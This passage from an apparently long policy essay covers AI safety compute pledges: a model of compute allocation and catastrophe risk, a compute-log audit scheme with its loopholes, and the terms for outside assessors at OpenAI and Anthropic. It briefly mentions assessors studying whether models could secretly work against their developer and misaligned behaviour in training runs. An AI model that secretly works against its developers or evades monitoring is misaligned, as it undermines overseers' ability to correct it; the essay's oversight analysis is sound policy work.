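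That threshold depends on the assumptions. Capability research becomes a better source of compute as its share of the total grows, because each cut causes less delay. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. With that much spent elsewhere, in his model it is better to take the compute from capability research, even if customers could use all the compute this freed.

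In Gan's main example, customers give up about two months' worth of average services over the 18 months, and safety research gets most of its extra compute early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Early compute helps more because the knowledge it produces reduces all later risks. This is a reason to avoid leaving most of the compute until the fourth year, which one reading of OpenAI's pledge allowed. Gan also finds that a developer loses little by fixing safety's share of compute before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

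These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the division of compute himself. He also assumed that the danger ends once AI reaches the top level, and that safety knowledge never goes out of date. In the model, the regulator can see and enforce how the developer allocates its compute, and the developer has no goals of its own. The real disputes about safety compute arose because outsiders couldn't see the allocation and the company had other goals.

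### Checking the compute records

Larsen and Dean propose a way to make the allocation visible. They designed it to check that companies are slowing down AI development, but much of it would also work for checking a safety pledge.

The developer first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who started the job, the type of chip, the hours used, and the model or data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent. The entry for a monitoring job must also identify the work it monitors. The log also includes transcripts of what models wrote, except where the developer has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

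The developer then converts the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, estimates how much capacity is idle, and sorts the jobs using AI and human reviewers. Any research that noticeably improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also helps safety. The remaining category can include work that isn't safety research, so someone checking a safety pledge would have to divide it further.

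About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, its conversion rates, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects it labels as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This sample would be good for catching large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the compute under that label went to capability research, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be about 96%. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description of it.

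As the last step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, first in the framework that California requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect this to make directors and chief executives check the figures more carefully themselves.

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version is robust enough against a company that is trying hard to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, it would be tolerable for checking a large category such as capability research, but far too much for checking a small safety share. In their sample disclosure, all research outside capabilities comes to 4% of compute, so an error of six points could hide that the company did no such research.

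Larsen and Dean worry most about two loopholes, misclassified research and outside compute that never enters the company's logs. A developer could exploit either without an outright lie, so they recommend that each report include an explicit denial that the developer has done so. They also accept that executives might deceive the auditor, or that staff might hide work from the executives.

Requiring publication also discourages companies from mislabelling other work as safety research. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, compute counts towards the safety minimum only if the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions, or donates the compute to outside safety nonprofits. If a company used this compute to improve its models, its competitors could copy the research. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's most advanced systems, because publishing the code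 would reveal secrets, and those systems may be the ones that most need study. The plan therefore starts with a minimum of about 5% and raises it if the arrangement works.

### What the embedded assessors may see

An auditor needs access to the company, and the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 show how hard that is to get. They set different terms for each of four embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

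| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Approved staff contacts; redaction and attestation rules |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown | One run; a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
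| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models and documents; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unknown | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI must also attest to employees' statements that Apollo can't establish independently. These rules protect a finished report fairly well. They do less to help Apollo find things out, because OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons,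 according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restriction comes from Apollo's own announcement.

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter someone who wanted to complain about a manager.

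OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Limits on a first trial are reasonable, especially for a company with valuable secrets, and OpenAI had no legal obligation to invite anyone. But Altman's promise didn't mention a trial, and these terms let assessors see much less than an employee can.

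Anthropic's plan is more ambitious. It says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and it has already given METR staff access to its systems. The evaluators are meant to monitor the measurements Anthropic published in September, verify safety practices and report incidents. Outsiders may therefore eventually be able to check the 6% for safety research, but the measurements don't include the number of safety staff.

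The subjects announced for OpenAI's assessors don't include its compute budget or safety staffing. Apollo will get the compute it needs for its own tests, but that doesn't entitle it to see how much compute OpenAI gives its safety researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments in general. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest. It should show how test results affect release decisions, which could reveal something about the safety team's authority.

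Checking budgets as well needn't take an assessor long. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, its team had six days on site and so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. A year's compute allocations, refused requests and safety posts would be far less to read. If companies object that these records reveal their research plans, the assessor could see the details in confidence and publish only the totals.

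### Spending or results

Even an accurate audit would show only how much a developer puts into safety, not what the work achieves. A company that promised a quarter of its compute to safety could keep that promise by running useless experiments, and would break it if it solved its safety problems with a tenth. Gan's assumptions lend this objection some support, since half of the learning in his model needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns.

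The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the law might require a company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. The company could then choose the cheapest way to become safer, including safer but less efficient designs. This limit is extremely loose by the standards of other industries, as the project acknowledges. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

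A rule based on results needs a reliable measure of this risk, and nobody has one yet. Companies would press assessors to lower their estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. The paper also warns that the rule could reward companies for reducing immediate risks while neglecting long-term research. A commitment of compute makes most sense for long-term research, such as Superalignment's, because the results may take years to appear.

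Other researchers would wait for evidence of danger. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI passes one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer activities. This avoids diverting resources if the danger never appears. But a safety team that has been getting 5% of the compute probably can't make good use of 25% immediately, because it would need more people and experiments ready to run. A smaller guaranteed share beforehand would help it prepare.

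The redrafted pledge avoids some of the waste because it reserves compute without requiring anyone to use it. If researchers leave part of the reserve idle, the company can lend it to other teams and record the loan. The auditor can then ask the researchers whether they had run out of good experiments, lacked the staff to run them, or had been discouraged from asking for compute.
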